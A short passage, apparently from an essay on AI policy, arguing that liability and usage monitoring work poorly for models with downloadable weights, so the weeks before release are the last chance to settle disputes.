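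Liability also works badly if the harm exceeds what the company owns, or if nobody can show which model an attacker used. Monitoring works only if the developer can see how people use the model and cut them off, which it cannot do once they have downloaded the weights. For models with downloadable weights, the weeks before release are the last chance to settle a dispute.
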